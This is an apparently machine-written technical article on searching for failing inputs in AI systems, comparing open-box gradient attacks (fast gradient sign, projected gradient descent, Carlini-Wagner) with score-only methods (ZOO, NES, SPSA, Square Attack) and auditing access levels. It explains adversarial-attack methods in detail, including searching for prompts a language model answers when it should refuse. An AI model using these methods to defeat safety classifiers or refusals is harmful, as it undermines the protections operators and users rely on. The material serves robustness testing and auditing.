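# Open-box and closed-box testing of AI systems: what gradient access changes in the search for failures

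## Searching for a failing input, and what the tester is allowed to see

Falsification is the search for an input on which a system violates a stated requirement. The tester wants one such input, which many papers call a counterexample. Control engineers use the word "falsification" for simulated tests in which they look for the gust of wind or the braking manoeuvre that makes an aircraft or a car crash. Machine-learning researchers call a similar search an adversarial attack. They look for a slight change to a photograph that makes an image classifier mislabel it, or for a prompt that a language model answers when it should refuse.

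In open-box testing, the tester can use the system's internal numbers to work out which changes to an input would bring a failure closer, while in closed-box testing, the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs. (Most sources say "white-box" and "black-box".) The difference matters most when failures are rare. A language model accepts more prompts than anyone could try, and a tester who picks them without guidance may search for a long time and find nothing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this makes closed-box tests unreliable at finding failures that ordinary test sets miss.

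### The system, the permitted inputs and the margin

A falsification problem has three parts, the first of which is the system, meaning anything that turns an input x into behaviour. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) deals with software that controls machines, where x is a sequence of disturbances such as sensor noise, weather and the behaviour of other drivers. The survey defines the problem as finding x such that f(x) ∉ ψ, where f turns the disturbances into a course of events and ψ is the set of courses of events that meet the requirement.

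A count of failures means little unless the tester also states which inputs were allowed. A tester who may change a photograph of a cat without limit can paint a dog over the cat, and one who may place cars anywhere can put a car a metre in front of a moving truck. Engineers learn nothing from either failure. Image tests therefore usually allow only changes too small to alter what a person sees. Khandait (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026*, describes a contest between falsification tools with two sets of rules. One allows any piecewise continuous input signals, and the other places further constraints on them.

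Finally, the tester turns the requirement into a number, the margin m(x), which is zero or negative if the system fails on input x and positive otherwise. The tester then searches for a failing input by changing x to lower m(x) until it reaches zero. Corso and colleagues call such a number a cost function and allow thresholds other than zero. Control engineers often call it robustness.

An image classifier computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. Its margin on an image is the score of the right label minus the highest score among the wrong ones. If a photograph of a cat scores 4.1 for "cat" and 3.9 for the runner-up, "dog", the margin is 0.2. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) counts a tie, where the margin is zero, as an error. "Margin" also has a second meaning in this literature. *MMA Training* (2018) uses it for the smallest change to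 the input that produces an error, and calls the difference of scores the "logit margin" (a logit is a raw score, before conversion to a probability). The two margins reach zero together, but a tiny change to a photograph can produce an error even when the difference of scores is large.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it scores every token in its vocabulary. The simplest requirement forbids a single token. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) record a target token's score minus the highest score. Reversing the sign and comparing only with the other tokens gives a margin, which is the highest score among the other tokens minus the forbidden token's score.

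That works if the model always outputs its top-scoring token. Models often draw tokens at random according to their probabilities instead, so the same prompt can fail on one run and pass on the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester can set a threshold for that chance and define the margin as the threshold minus the elicitation probability. A requirement about meaning, such as "give no instructions for making a poison", has no ready formula, so the tester has to use a numerical stand-in. The search lowers the stand-in's value, but somebody still has to check whether the output is really a failure.

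For vehicles, the margin can be a distance. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) studies a car with adaptive cruise control that must brake behind another car. A run fails if the gap between the cars reaches zero within ten seconds, so the smallest gap during the run, the miss distance, serves as a margin.

When a requirement has several clauses, the margin has to combine them. Corso and colleagues give the rule that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Either separation is enough on its own, so the margin at each moment is the larger of two numbers, the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100. The margin of the whole flight is the lowest of these values. If two aircraft fly at the same height and are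 700 feet apart at their closest, the margin is 200.

The definition fixes only the sign of the margin, but a good margin also shrinks as inputs get closer to failure. A function that equals 1 on every passing input and −1 on every failing one fits the definition, yet it is useless for guiding a search because every passing input gets the same value, however close it is to failure.

### Finding a failure, proving there is none, estimating how often

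Falsification searches for a permitted x with m(x) ≤ 0, while verification tries to prove that every permitted x has m(x) > 0. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that the two problems differ by a single negation, but that falsification is easier because it need not cover the whole set of inputs and can work with fewer assumptions about the system. Verification must account for every possible course of events, which is why, according to Corso and colleagues, formal proof often has difficulty with large systems. A falsifier can settle the question only by finding a failing input, because an empty search does not prove that none exists.

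A third task is to estimate how often failures occur, which, unlike falsification, requires a probability distribution over the inputs. Corso and colleagues define the failure probability as the expected share of failures when inputs come from that distribution. They also describe an intermediate task, the search for the single most likely failure. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz, Corso and Moss, MIT Press, 2026) has a similar division. Penguin Random House's description of the book lists falsification and failure probability estimation under sampling-based methods, and reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system could get into, under formal methods.

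The cruise-control example shows how much the tasks differ in practice. Dietrich and colleagues begin with a set of starting conditions that are safe in a simplified model where the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared. They then simulate a car that can brake at only 3. A falsifier could stop after the first collision, but one collision isn't enough to give Dietrich and colleagues what they want, which is an upper bound, at a stated confidence, on the probability of a collision from that set.

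Estimating how often a model fails takes a lot of computation when failures are rare. Wu and Hilton took small language models of one, two and four layers and chose tokens that are the model's top prediction on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They gave each estimation method a budget of 65,536 model calls, at which plain sampling is almost useless, and ran each model more than four billion times per input distribution to measure the true frequencies. The best methods used gradients to search for inputs that produce the token, then corrected the estimate for the bias introduced by the search. These estimates depend on the search succeeding. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest tokens such searches often find no triggering input, and the estimate drops to zero.

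### Weights, the forward pass and the backward pass

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers that the developer sets by training and that stay fixed during a test. A large language model has billions of them. In a forward pass, the computer combines the input numbers (such as the brightness of each pixel) with the weights, layer by layer, to produce the scores. The intermediate results are called activations. The tester computes the margin from the scores.

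The gradient lists how fast the margin changes as each input number changes. A miniature network illustrates where it comes from. The network has two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, two intermediate values, h₁ = 3x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂, and the margin m = 2h₁ − 0.5h₂. A real network also applies a nonlinear step between layers, such as replacing negative values with zero, but that would change nothing here because both intermediate values are positive. The forward pass gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 3 and m = 0.5, so the input passes.

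The backward pass works through the same arithmetic in reverse. The margin rises by 2 for each unit of h₁ and falls by 0.5 for each unit of h₂. One unit of x₁ adds 3 to h₁ and 1 to h₂, so it changes the margin by 2 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. One unit of x₂ subtracts 1 from h₁ and adds 1 to h₂, so it changes the margin by −2 − 0.5 = −2.5. The gradient is (5.5, −2.5). The tester can tell from this that lowering x₁ reduces the margin faster than changing x₂ does, and that lowering x₁ by 0.1 should reduce the margin by 0.55. At x₁ = 0.9 the margin is −0.05, as predicted, so the tester has found a failing input.

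A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, and it computes every entry of the gradient at once, however many there are. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the gradient has 150,528 entries. A tester without a backward pass could approximate it by changing one input number slightly at a time and rerunning the model, but this would take 150,528 extra runs. In a real network, the gradient changes from one input to the next, so it is a good guide only to the effects of small changes.

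During training, developers use the backward pass to compute gradients for the weights, then adjust the weights to make errors rarer. A tester keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to cause an error. Words can't be changed by small amounts the way numbers can, but Wu and Hilton still use gradients on text to roughly estimate how much a token's score would change if a different token were at a given position in the prompt.

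### Levels of access

With output-only access, the tester submits the cat photograph and gets back the word "cat". The only margin the tester can compute from this is the one that always equals 1 or −1, so the tester learns that the photograph passed but not whether it nearly failed.

With score access, the tester also sees the numbers behind the answer, such as 4.1 for "cat" and 3.9 for "dog". The tester can then see which of two unsuccessful attempts came closer to causing a failure and build on that one. For language models, the scores are logits or log-probabilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators can also use these to read off how likely an output is, instead of sampling many answers and counting. Testers of simulated vehicles often have a numerical margin without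 special permission, because they can calculate the miss distance from the car positions the simulator returns. Dietrich and colleagues, however, use only a report of whether there was a collision.

Gradient access adds the 150,528 rates, which give the tester a direction in which to change the photograph next. With scores alone, the tester knows only how good the last attempt was. Gradient access does not require a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run computations on the model, including gradients, through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

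Someone who holds the full weights can do all of this on their own machines. They can also compute the gradient of any quantity, including one deep inside the network, and replace a component that blocks the backward pass. Or they can look for internal activations that would cause a failure before looking for an input that produces them, which Casper and colleagues call a latent space attack. Full weights also allow work largely unrelated to searching for inputs, such as fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples).

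### Why "white-box" is a loose term

Writers on audits and writers on control systems draw the line between open-box and closed-box access in different places, and writers on audits also disagree with each other. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues call it grey-box, their middle category, if the evaluator brings only new data, and white-box if the evaluator also chooses the loss function. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning in a separate "outside-the-box" category with documents and source code. Casper and colleagues class training data as outside-the-box, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes it in white-box access and uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has logs and prompts but no weights.

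The control literature differs more deeply in what it means by "white-box". Corso and colleagues call a system white-box if it can be described analytically or in a formal modelling language, and their main example of a white-box method is formal proof. They treat a neural network with millions or billions of parameters as a black box even when the tester has every weight, because it is too large for the proof techniques. Yet a tester can easily run a backward pass through such a network. Stanford AI Lab writes in a summary of the survey that white-box methods do not scale to large networks, which is best read as a claim about formal proof.

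Open-box testing can refer to three different activities. Formal proof uses the weights to establish that no permitted input fails. Other researchers read activations to learn what the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. If no classifier could predict from the activations whether a user had come across as conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than any number of sample conversations. Parulekar and Liu also work on activations, but they use the gradient of a probability distribution fitted to those activations to estimate a failure rate. The third activity, gradient search, follows the gradient of the margin with respect to the input to find a failing input. The tester may need open-box access to find that input, but anyone who can run the system can submit it and check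 the failure.

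## How a gradient guides the search

A tester learns far more from a backward pass when the system has many inputs. The gradient shows which way to move each one, and thousands of tiny moves in the right direction have a large combined effect.

### A linear example with 10,000 inputs

Suppose a system has 10,000 inputs and a linear margin, m(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where b is a constant. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The margin is currently 0.8, and the perturbation budget lets the tester change each input by up to 0.01.

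The gradient of a linear function is its list of weights. The tester therefore lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one, each by the full 0.01. Each change lowers the margin by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 1.0, to −0.2, and the system fails.

A tester without the gradient might instead toss a coin to decide which way to change each input. Roughly half the changes then lower the margin and half raise it, so they nearly cancel out. A sum of n random terms, each +0.0001 or −0.0001, has a standard deviation of √n × 0.0001, or 0.01 when n is 10,000, so the margin usually stays between 0.79 and 0.81. The system fails only if at least 9,000 of the 10,000 tosses give changes that lower the margin. The chance of that is below one in 10¹³⁸⁹ by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of this kind, so repeating the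 tosses won't help.

In general, if there are n weights of size w and the budget is ε per input, a step along the gradient's signs moves the margin by nεw, and a random step moves it by about √n × εw. The ratio is √n, which is 100 here and about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. If the weights differ in size, the ratio is Σ|wᵢ| / √(Σwᵢ²), which equals √n when the weights are all the same size and falls to 1 when a single input has all the influence. The gradient therefore helps most when many inputs each have a small influence. In a simulated driving test with five adjustable numbers, the ratio can't exceed √5, or about 2.2.

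Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the same arithmetic to explain why image classifiers fail on slightly altered photographs. They argued that neural networks are too linear, whereas many researchers had suspected that they were too nonlinear. Even if no pixel changes by more than a fixed small amount, the combined effect on the output grows in proportion to the number of pixels. In their experiments on handwritten digits, a network misclassified 89.4% of images altered using the gradient. Training such a network on images with random noise of the same size lowered this error rate only to 86.2%, while training on gradient-altered images lowered it to 17.9%.

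### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the argument into a search method that needs a single backward pass. It uses a loss L, the number that developers reduce during training, which is high when the network gives the right label a low probability. Raising the loss usually lowers the margin. The formula is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

where x is the original image, ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and ε is the budget per pixel. The tester runs the image through the network, computes the gradient, throws away everything except the sign of each entry, and moves each pixel up or down by ε accordingly.

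The budget limits each pixel separately, so the tester gains nothing by changing the less important pixels by less than the limit, and can ignore the sizes. In the miniature network of the previous section, the margin was 0.5 and its gradient was (5.5, −2.5). Lowering x₁ by 0.1 brought the margin to −0.05, and raising x₂ by 0.1 as well brings it to −0.3.

The step is the best possible one if the system is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a linear classifier that tells handwritten threes from sevens, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They allowed each pixel to change by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a plainly visible change. They also show an example on GoogLeNet, a network for ordinary photographs, with a change of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record.

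In a curved system, one big step can overshoot. Suppose that changing one input by δ gives a margin of 0.4 − 20δ + 200δ², and the budget is 0.1. The gradient at the start is −20, so the tester expects a full step to bring the margin down to −1.6. The margin there is actually 0.4, the same as at the start, because the curve has come back up. A failing input lies halfway along, at δ = 0.05, where the margin is −0.1.

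Developers who rely on one-step attacks can therefore believe their systems are safer than they are. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports on networks trained to resist the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With a budget of 8/255, which limits changes to each pixel value to eight of the 255 brightness steps, the networks classified 84.89% of unaltered images correctly but 0.00% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four stronger attacks.

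### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and compute a new gradient after each one. In the curved example, a tester who takes steps of 0.025 gets a margin of 0.025 after the first and −0.1 after the second. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent, the standard test for image classifiers. Each step follows the formula

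xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255 to generate failing inputs for training. A pixel that starts at a brightness of 100 can then range from 92 to 108. If the pixel's entry in the gradient stays positive, the pixel reaches 108 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection puts it back at 108. But the other pixels are changing too, and if their changes make this pixel's entry negative, the next step lowers it to 106.

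The step size has to suit the budget. With steps of 8, a pixel that starts at its original value jumps to the edge of its range and skips the values in between. Ten steps of 0.5 are too small to reach the edge, but ten steps of 2 are enough to cross the whole range of 16.

Forty steps need 40 forward and 40 backward passes, about as much computation as running the model 120 times. Without backward passes, a single step on a CIFAR-10 image would take 3,072 extra runs, one for each number in the image.

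Where the search ends depends on where it starts, so testers repeat it from different random points in the permitted range. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of several images. For each image, the searches ended about as far apart as random points in the range, but their final losses were nearly the same. From this they conjectured that no other method that relies on gradients alone would find inputs with much higher loss. They acknowledged that isolated inputs with much higher loss could still exist and that their searches would have missed them.

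Later measurements give the conjecture mixed support. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a 40-step search usually leaves accuracy only about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does, and takes much less computation. But for one network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, accuracy was 51.31% after a 50-step search and 42.43% under AutoAttack. These comparisons don't test the conjecture directly, because one of AutoAttack's four attacks uses no gradients. They do show that a tester who runs only one kind of search can miss many failures.

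### The smallest change, and the choice of loss

Projected gradient descent looks for any failure within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead look for the smallest change δ that makes the network output a particular wrong label t. They minimise

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, f is a function that is zero or below exactly when the network outputs t, and c is a constant that sets how much a failure is worth compared with a small change. If c is too low, the search stays close to the original photograph and never reaches a failure. If it is too high, the search rushes to a failure and changes the image more than it needs to. Carlini and Wagner try 20 values of c for each image, with 10,000 gradient steps for each value. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1 without a projection, they write each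 pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range, and search over w.

They compared seven choices of f. One of the best was the highest raw score among the other labels minus the raw score of t, with negative values set to zero. Apart from that cut-off, this is the margin the previous section gave for a forbidden token. With this f, the search succeeded every time on handwritten digits with randomly chosen target labels. When they used probabilities instead of raw scores in the same formula, the search succeeded only 44% of the time.

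Raw scores and probabilities rank the labels in the same order, but their gradients can differ greatly in size. If a network chooses between two labels, it gives the right one a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the right label's raw score minus the other's. When m is 14, the probability is 0.999999, and lowering m to 13 changes it by about a millionth. The search has made progress by lowering m, but the probability has hardly moved, so its gradient is close to zero.

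Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has the same weakness because it is the negative logarithm of that probability. For a loss of this kind, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original images and 2⁻¹ near the closest failing inputs. No single c suits both places, because a c large enough to start the search is far too large near a failure. A search that uses only the signs of the gradient's entries is less sensitive to this difference, until the entries get so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

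A training method called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner used the better search on networks trained this way and found failing inputs for every image they tried.

### Searching for disagreement instead of a wrong label

A tester can use the same backward pass for any goal that can be written as a smooth function of the input. *DeepXplore*, for example, looks for inputs on which several networks trained for the same job disagree. A person doesn't need to label each test image, because if one driving network steers left and another steers right on the same road, at least one of them is probably wrong.

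In an example with two networks, A and B, that tell cars from faces, the tool starts from a photograph of a red car that both classify correctly. In simplified form, it then changes the pixels to increase

p_A(car | x) − p_B(car | x) + λ · h(x)

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that A and B give to "car", h(x) is the output of a neuron (one of the network's internal units) that has so far been inactive, and λ is the weight given to activating it. At each step, the tool computes the gradient of this sum with respect to the pixels and moves the image in that direction. The user can add constraints to keep the result realistic, for example by allowing only changes in lighting.

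The neuron term is meant to make tests exercise more of the network. A picture of a clown, for example, might activate neurons for "nose" and "red" together, a combination that ordinary test images rarely produce. DeepXplore defines "neuron coverage" as the share of neurons that a set of tests activates, and its inputs achieved 34.4% higher coverage than the same number of randomly picked ones. However, a test can activate many neurons without revealing a fault.

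The disagreements between networks are more persuasive. Across 15 networks for tasks such as driving and malware detection, DeepXplore produced a failing input about once a second on an ordinary laptop. One driving network correctly turned left when shown a photograph of a road, but turned right, towards the guardrail, when the tool darkened the picture slightly. The method misses any mistake that all the networks share, which is a real gap if they learned from similar data.

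### Where the search gets stuck

A gradient search can stop at a local minimum, a point where the margin is still positive but every small change raises it. A failing input may lie just beyond a region of higher margins. Random restarts help because some may begin on the far side of that region. Carlini and Wagner use several starting points for this reason, but no number of restarts guarantees that the search will find a failing input.

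In a flat region, the gradient is zero and the tester has no direction to follow, as with the margin that always equals 1 or −1. Carlini and Wagner describe a subtler case, in which the tester lets a pixel value run past its maximum and clips it only when computing the score. Further small changes to that value don't affect the score, so the tester can't tell from the gradient that bringing the pixel back down would help. Carlini and Wagner's tanh formula is meant to avoid this. Some defended networks also have useless gradients even though failing inputs remain, a problem known as gradient masking.

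Gradients are also less reliable when the budget limits how many pixels may change but not how much each one changes, because the gradient describes small changes and a pixel may go from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) therefore uses the gradient only to suggest changes. Its search, called GRS, then runs the network on the altered image and uses the loss to decide whether to keep the change. In 17 of its 18 main settings, GRS was at least as strong as the best single attack in sAA, an existing set of attacks for the same task. On CIFAR-10, GRS found failures in 455 cases where no attack in sAA did. But sAA found failures in 263 cases that GRS missed, so even strong searches miss some failures.

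These searches examine only inputs close to one starting input. A classifier that labels a photograph of a cat correctly after every change of up to 8/255 may still mislabel a photograph of the same cat taken from behind.

Even that small neighbourhood usually contains a failure, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network classified the image as, say, a cat with more than 90% confidence. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. If the images that a network confidently labels "cat" fill nearly the whole space, any photograph of a dog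 has some of them close by. The estimate may be high partly because the searches started from noise. Still, across 18 networks, those with lower estimates tended to have higher robust accuracy, as the explanation predicts.

### How the strongest image classifiers stand

An ordinary classifier has no resistance to these searches. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists one that classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0.0% under attack with a budget of 8/255. The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers run a gradient search on each batch of training images and train the network on the results. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used this method to train a network that classified 46% of images correctly under gradient attack, and 64% when attackers could not use its gradients.

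The best network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard now has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and gets 93.68% of unaltered images right. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it on 300 million synthetic images. Some later publications give a higher record. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, names MeanSparse as the most robust network, with 75.28%. That is its AutoAttack score. RobustBench lists 73.10%, from an attack that works around the operation MeanSparse adds to the network.

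Scores are lower on CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same size in 100 classes. RobustBench lists the best network's robust accuracy on it as 42.66%. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual budget is half as large, at 4/255. Bunzel gives the leaderboard's best AutoAttack score as 62.12%, again for a version of MeanSparse, so a more specific attack might lower it too. That list is missing a stronger result from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which reports 71.0% for a network of a billion parameters trained on about a billion images.

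Progress on the leaderboard seems to have slowed. In July 2026, Bunzel found no entry newer than 2024. Robust networks also do worse on ordinary images. The ImageNet leader classifies 78.80% of them correctly, while the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 91.0%. Salvatore and colleagues point out that all the robustness scores are upper bounds, because a better search could find failures that AutoAttack misses.

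A score of 100% is also unrealistic under the present rules. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and extrapolated the results, which suggested that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off at around 90%. They then showed people the images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that people would also get only about 90% of attacked images right, because the attack had changed roughly a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fitted. Some of the "failures" counted against the best classifiers are therefore images that a person would get wrong too.

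## How to search without gradients

A tester who can't run a backward pass can estimate the gradient from the system's scores, make random changes to the input and keep the ones that help, or compute gradients on a different model and hope that the system under test fails on the same inputs. Researchers developed all three methods on image classifiers, mostly between 2017 and 2019, and in several cases compared them with an open-box search on the same task.

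### Estimating the gradient from scores

The simplest way to estimate the gradient is to change one input number at a time, a method called finite differences. In the linear example with 10,000 inputs, this takes one query for the starting margin and one more for each input, or 10,001 in total. The estimate is exact because the system is linear, so the tester can take the same step as someone with a backward pass and reach the same failing input. Doing so takes thousands of times as much computation.

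Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on this idea. They measure each slope with two queries, one on either side of the current image:

(m(x + h·eᵢ) − m(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

where eᵢ is a change to input number i alone and h is 0.0001. Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier they attacked, has 268,203 input numbers, so one full gradient would take 536,406 queries, and a search may need hundreds of gradients. ZOO therefore doesn't wait for a full gradient. It picks 128 input numbers at random, estimates their slopes, changes those numbers and picks another 128.

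In other respects ZOO copies Carlini and Wagner's search, which works best on raw scores. A closed-box tester usually gets only probabilities, but can recover the margin between two labels' raw scores by taking logarithms, because the labels' log probabilities differ by exactly the same amount.

On CIFAR-10, ZOO found a failing input for every image, as did Carlini and Wagner's open-box search. ZOO's changes to the images were about 11% larger on average, and it took 3.4 minutes per image, compared with 12 seconds for the open-box search. On Inception-v3, ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of images and the open-box search on all of them. ZOO's changes were about three times as large, and it used up to 384,000 queries per image.

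A tester can also change every input at once, in a random direction, and measure the slope along that direction. The estimate of the gradient is then an average over n random directions u₁ to uₙ:

ĝ = (1/n) · Σ [(m(x + σuᵢ) − m(x − σuᵢ)) / 2σ] · uᵢ

where σ is a small step. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, draw the entries of each direction from a normal distribution, a method known as NES (natural evolution strategies). Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, make each entry 1 or −1 at random, which gives SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation).

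The miniature network from the first section, whose gradient is (5.5, −2.5), shows why the average works. Along the direction (1, 1), the slope is 5.5 − 2.5 = 3, so this direction contributes 3 × (1, 1) = (3, 3). Along (1, −1), the slope is 5.5 + 2.5 = 8, so this direction contributes 8 × (1, −1) = (8, −8). Neither contribution is close to the gradient, but their average, (5.5, −2.5), is equal to it.

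With 10,000 inputs, the average needs many more directions to converge. Each true entry in the linear example is 0.01 or −0.01, while the random error in an average over 100 directions is about 0.1, so the estimate has the right sign for only about 54% of the inputs. It is still useful, because a step along the estimated signs lowers the margin by about 0.08, while a step with random signs usually moves it by 0.01 or less. Using the same 200 queries for ZOO's method would give the right sign for 100 inputs and leave the rest unchanged, which would lower the margin by only 0.01.

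But the system in that example fails only if 90% of the signs are right. Reaching that accuracy with random directions takes about 33,000 queries, three times as many as with finite differences. Random directions therefore save queries only when a rough estimate of the gradient is enough.

A rough estimate of the gradient is usually enough to attack an ordinary image classifier. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They aimed for a particular wrong label, chosen at random, which is harder than causing just any error. NES succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images with a median of 11,550 queries, about a fiftieth of the number needed to estimate one full gradient by ZOO's formula.

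Uesato and colleagues compared the estimators, using the same amount of computation for each, on another ImageNet network, ResNet-50, which classifies 75% of unaltered images correctly. They allowed changes of up to 2/255 and up to 300 steps. The table gives the network's remaining accuracy on 100 test images.

| Slopes measured per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
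| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

This version of ZOO lacked the shortcuts that Chen and colleagues added for large images, so the table fairly compares random directions with single inputs but does not fairly compare the complete attacks.

Uesato and colleagues also ran SPSA on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist gradient search. Projected gradient descent reduced the network's accuracy to 47%, and SPSA reduced it to 51%. Only 0.2% of images had a failure that SPSA found and projected gradient descent missed. With enough queries, a search using estimated gradients can find nearly as many failures as one using real gradients, even on a defended network, though they report that it is orders of magnitude less efficient.

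### How the cost grows with the number of inputs

Optimization theory gives a general estimate of how much slower a search is without gradients. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) compares a method that receives the gradient at each step with one that receives only two values of the function. After k steps, the error is at most proportional to 1/√k for the gradient method and √d/√k for the two-value method, where d is the number of input variables. A tester without gradients therefore needs about d times as many steps to reach the same accuracy. Measuring more directions at each step reduces the number of steps but not the total number of queries.

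Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, concludes that methods using only function values usually need at most d times as many steps as standard gradient methods, where d is the number of variables. Duchi and colleagues prove that no method using only function values can improve on this factor of d by more than a constant or logarithmic factor.

These results hold under assumptions that an image classifier doesn't meet. The function must be convex, or bowl-shaped, so that a search can't get stuck in a local minimum. Its slopes and the region to be searched must also be bounded. The proof that the penalty is unavoidable also concerns noisy measurements and the hardest functions in a broad class. With noise, the number of steps can grow with the square of d if the tester gets only one measurement under each random condition and so can't compare two inputs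 under the same condition.

For a particular system, the penalty can be much smaller than d. On Inception-v3, which has 268,203 inputs, NES took only about 100 times as much computation as a 40-step open-box search would. One reason is that NES didn't need an accurate gradient. The other is probably that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar effects, so the search has fewer independent choices to make than there are pixels.

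Suppose the 10,000 inputs of the linear example fall into 100 blocks with equal weights within each block. A tester who knows this can change each block as a unit and find every sign with 101 queries instead of 10,001. ZOO uses the same shortcut on large images by searching for a pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, and enlarging it to cover the full picture. This cuts the number of slopes to estimate by a factor of 87.

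The shortcut fails when the only failing inputs need finer detail. For one photograph of a bagel, Chen and colleagues found no failing input of any kind with the 32 by 32 pattern. They then tried to make the network classify the bagel as a grand piano, a label it gave a probability of 0.0006%. They enlarged the pattern to 64 by 64 and later to 128 by 128, and concentrated on the regions where earlier changes had been largest. They first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or roughly 3.9 million queries.

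### Keeping the random changes that help

A tester with score access can also search without estimating the gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) randomly changes part of the image, queries the network, and keeps the change only if the margin has fallen.

The attack first covers the photograph with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering each colour by the full budget. At every later step, it picks a square at a random position and sets each of the three colours across the whole square to the top or bottom of the permitted range. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the squares start about 50 pixels across and shrink on a fixed schedule to 3 pixels. Every pixel stays at the edge of its range, as it does after a step of the fast gradient sign method.

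The square shape matters because many image classifiers begin by applying small square filters to every part of the picture. For a given number of changed pixels, a square fully covers the most filter positions. In a test on ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 when Andriushchenko and colleagues instead changed the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign.

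The full test covered 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, with a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Any wrong label counted as a success. The attack failed on 0.3% of images for Inception-v3 and on none for the other two networks. It averaged 197 queries on Inception-v3 and 73 and 31 on the others, while the best earlier closed-box attack needed 1.8 to 3 times as many. On VGG-16, the median was one query, so the opening stripes alone usually caused an error.

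These results depend as much on the networks as on the attack. None of the three had any defence, and the perturbation budget was about three times the 4/255 now usual for ImageNet.

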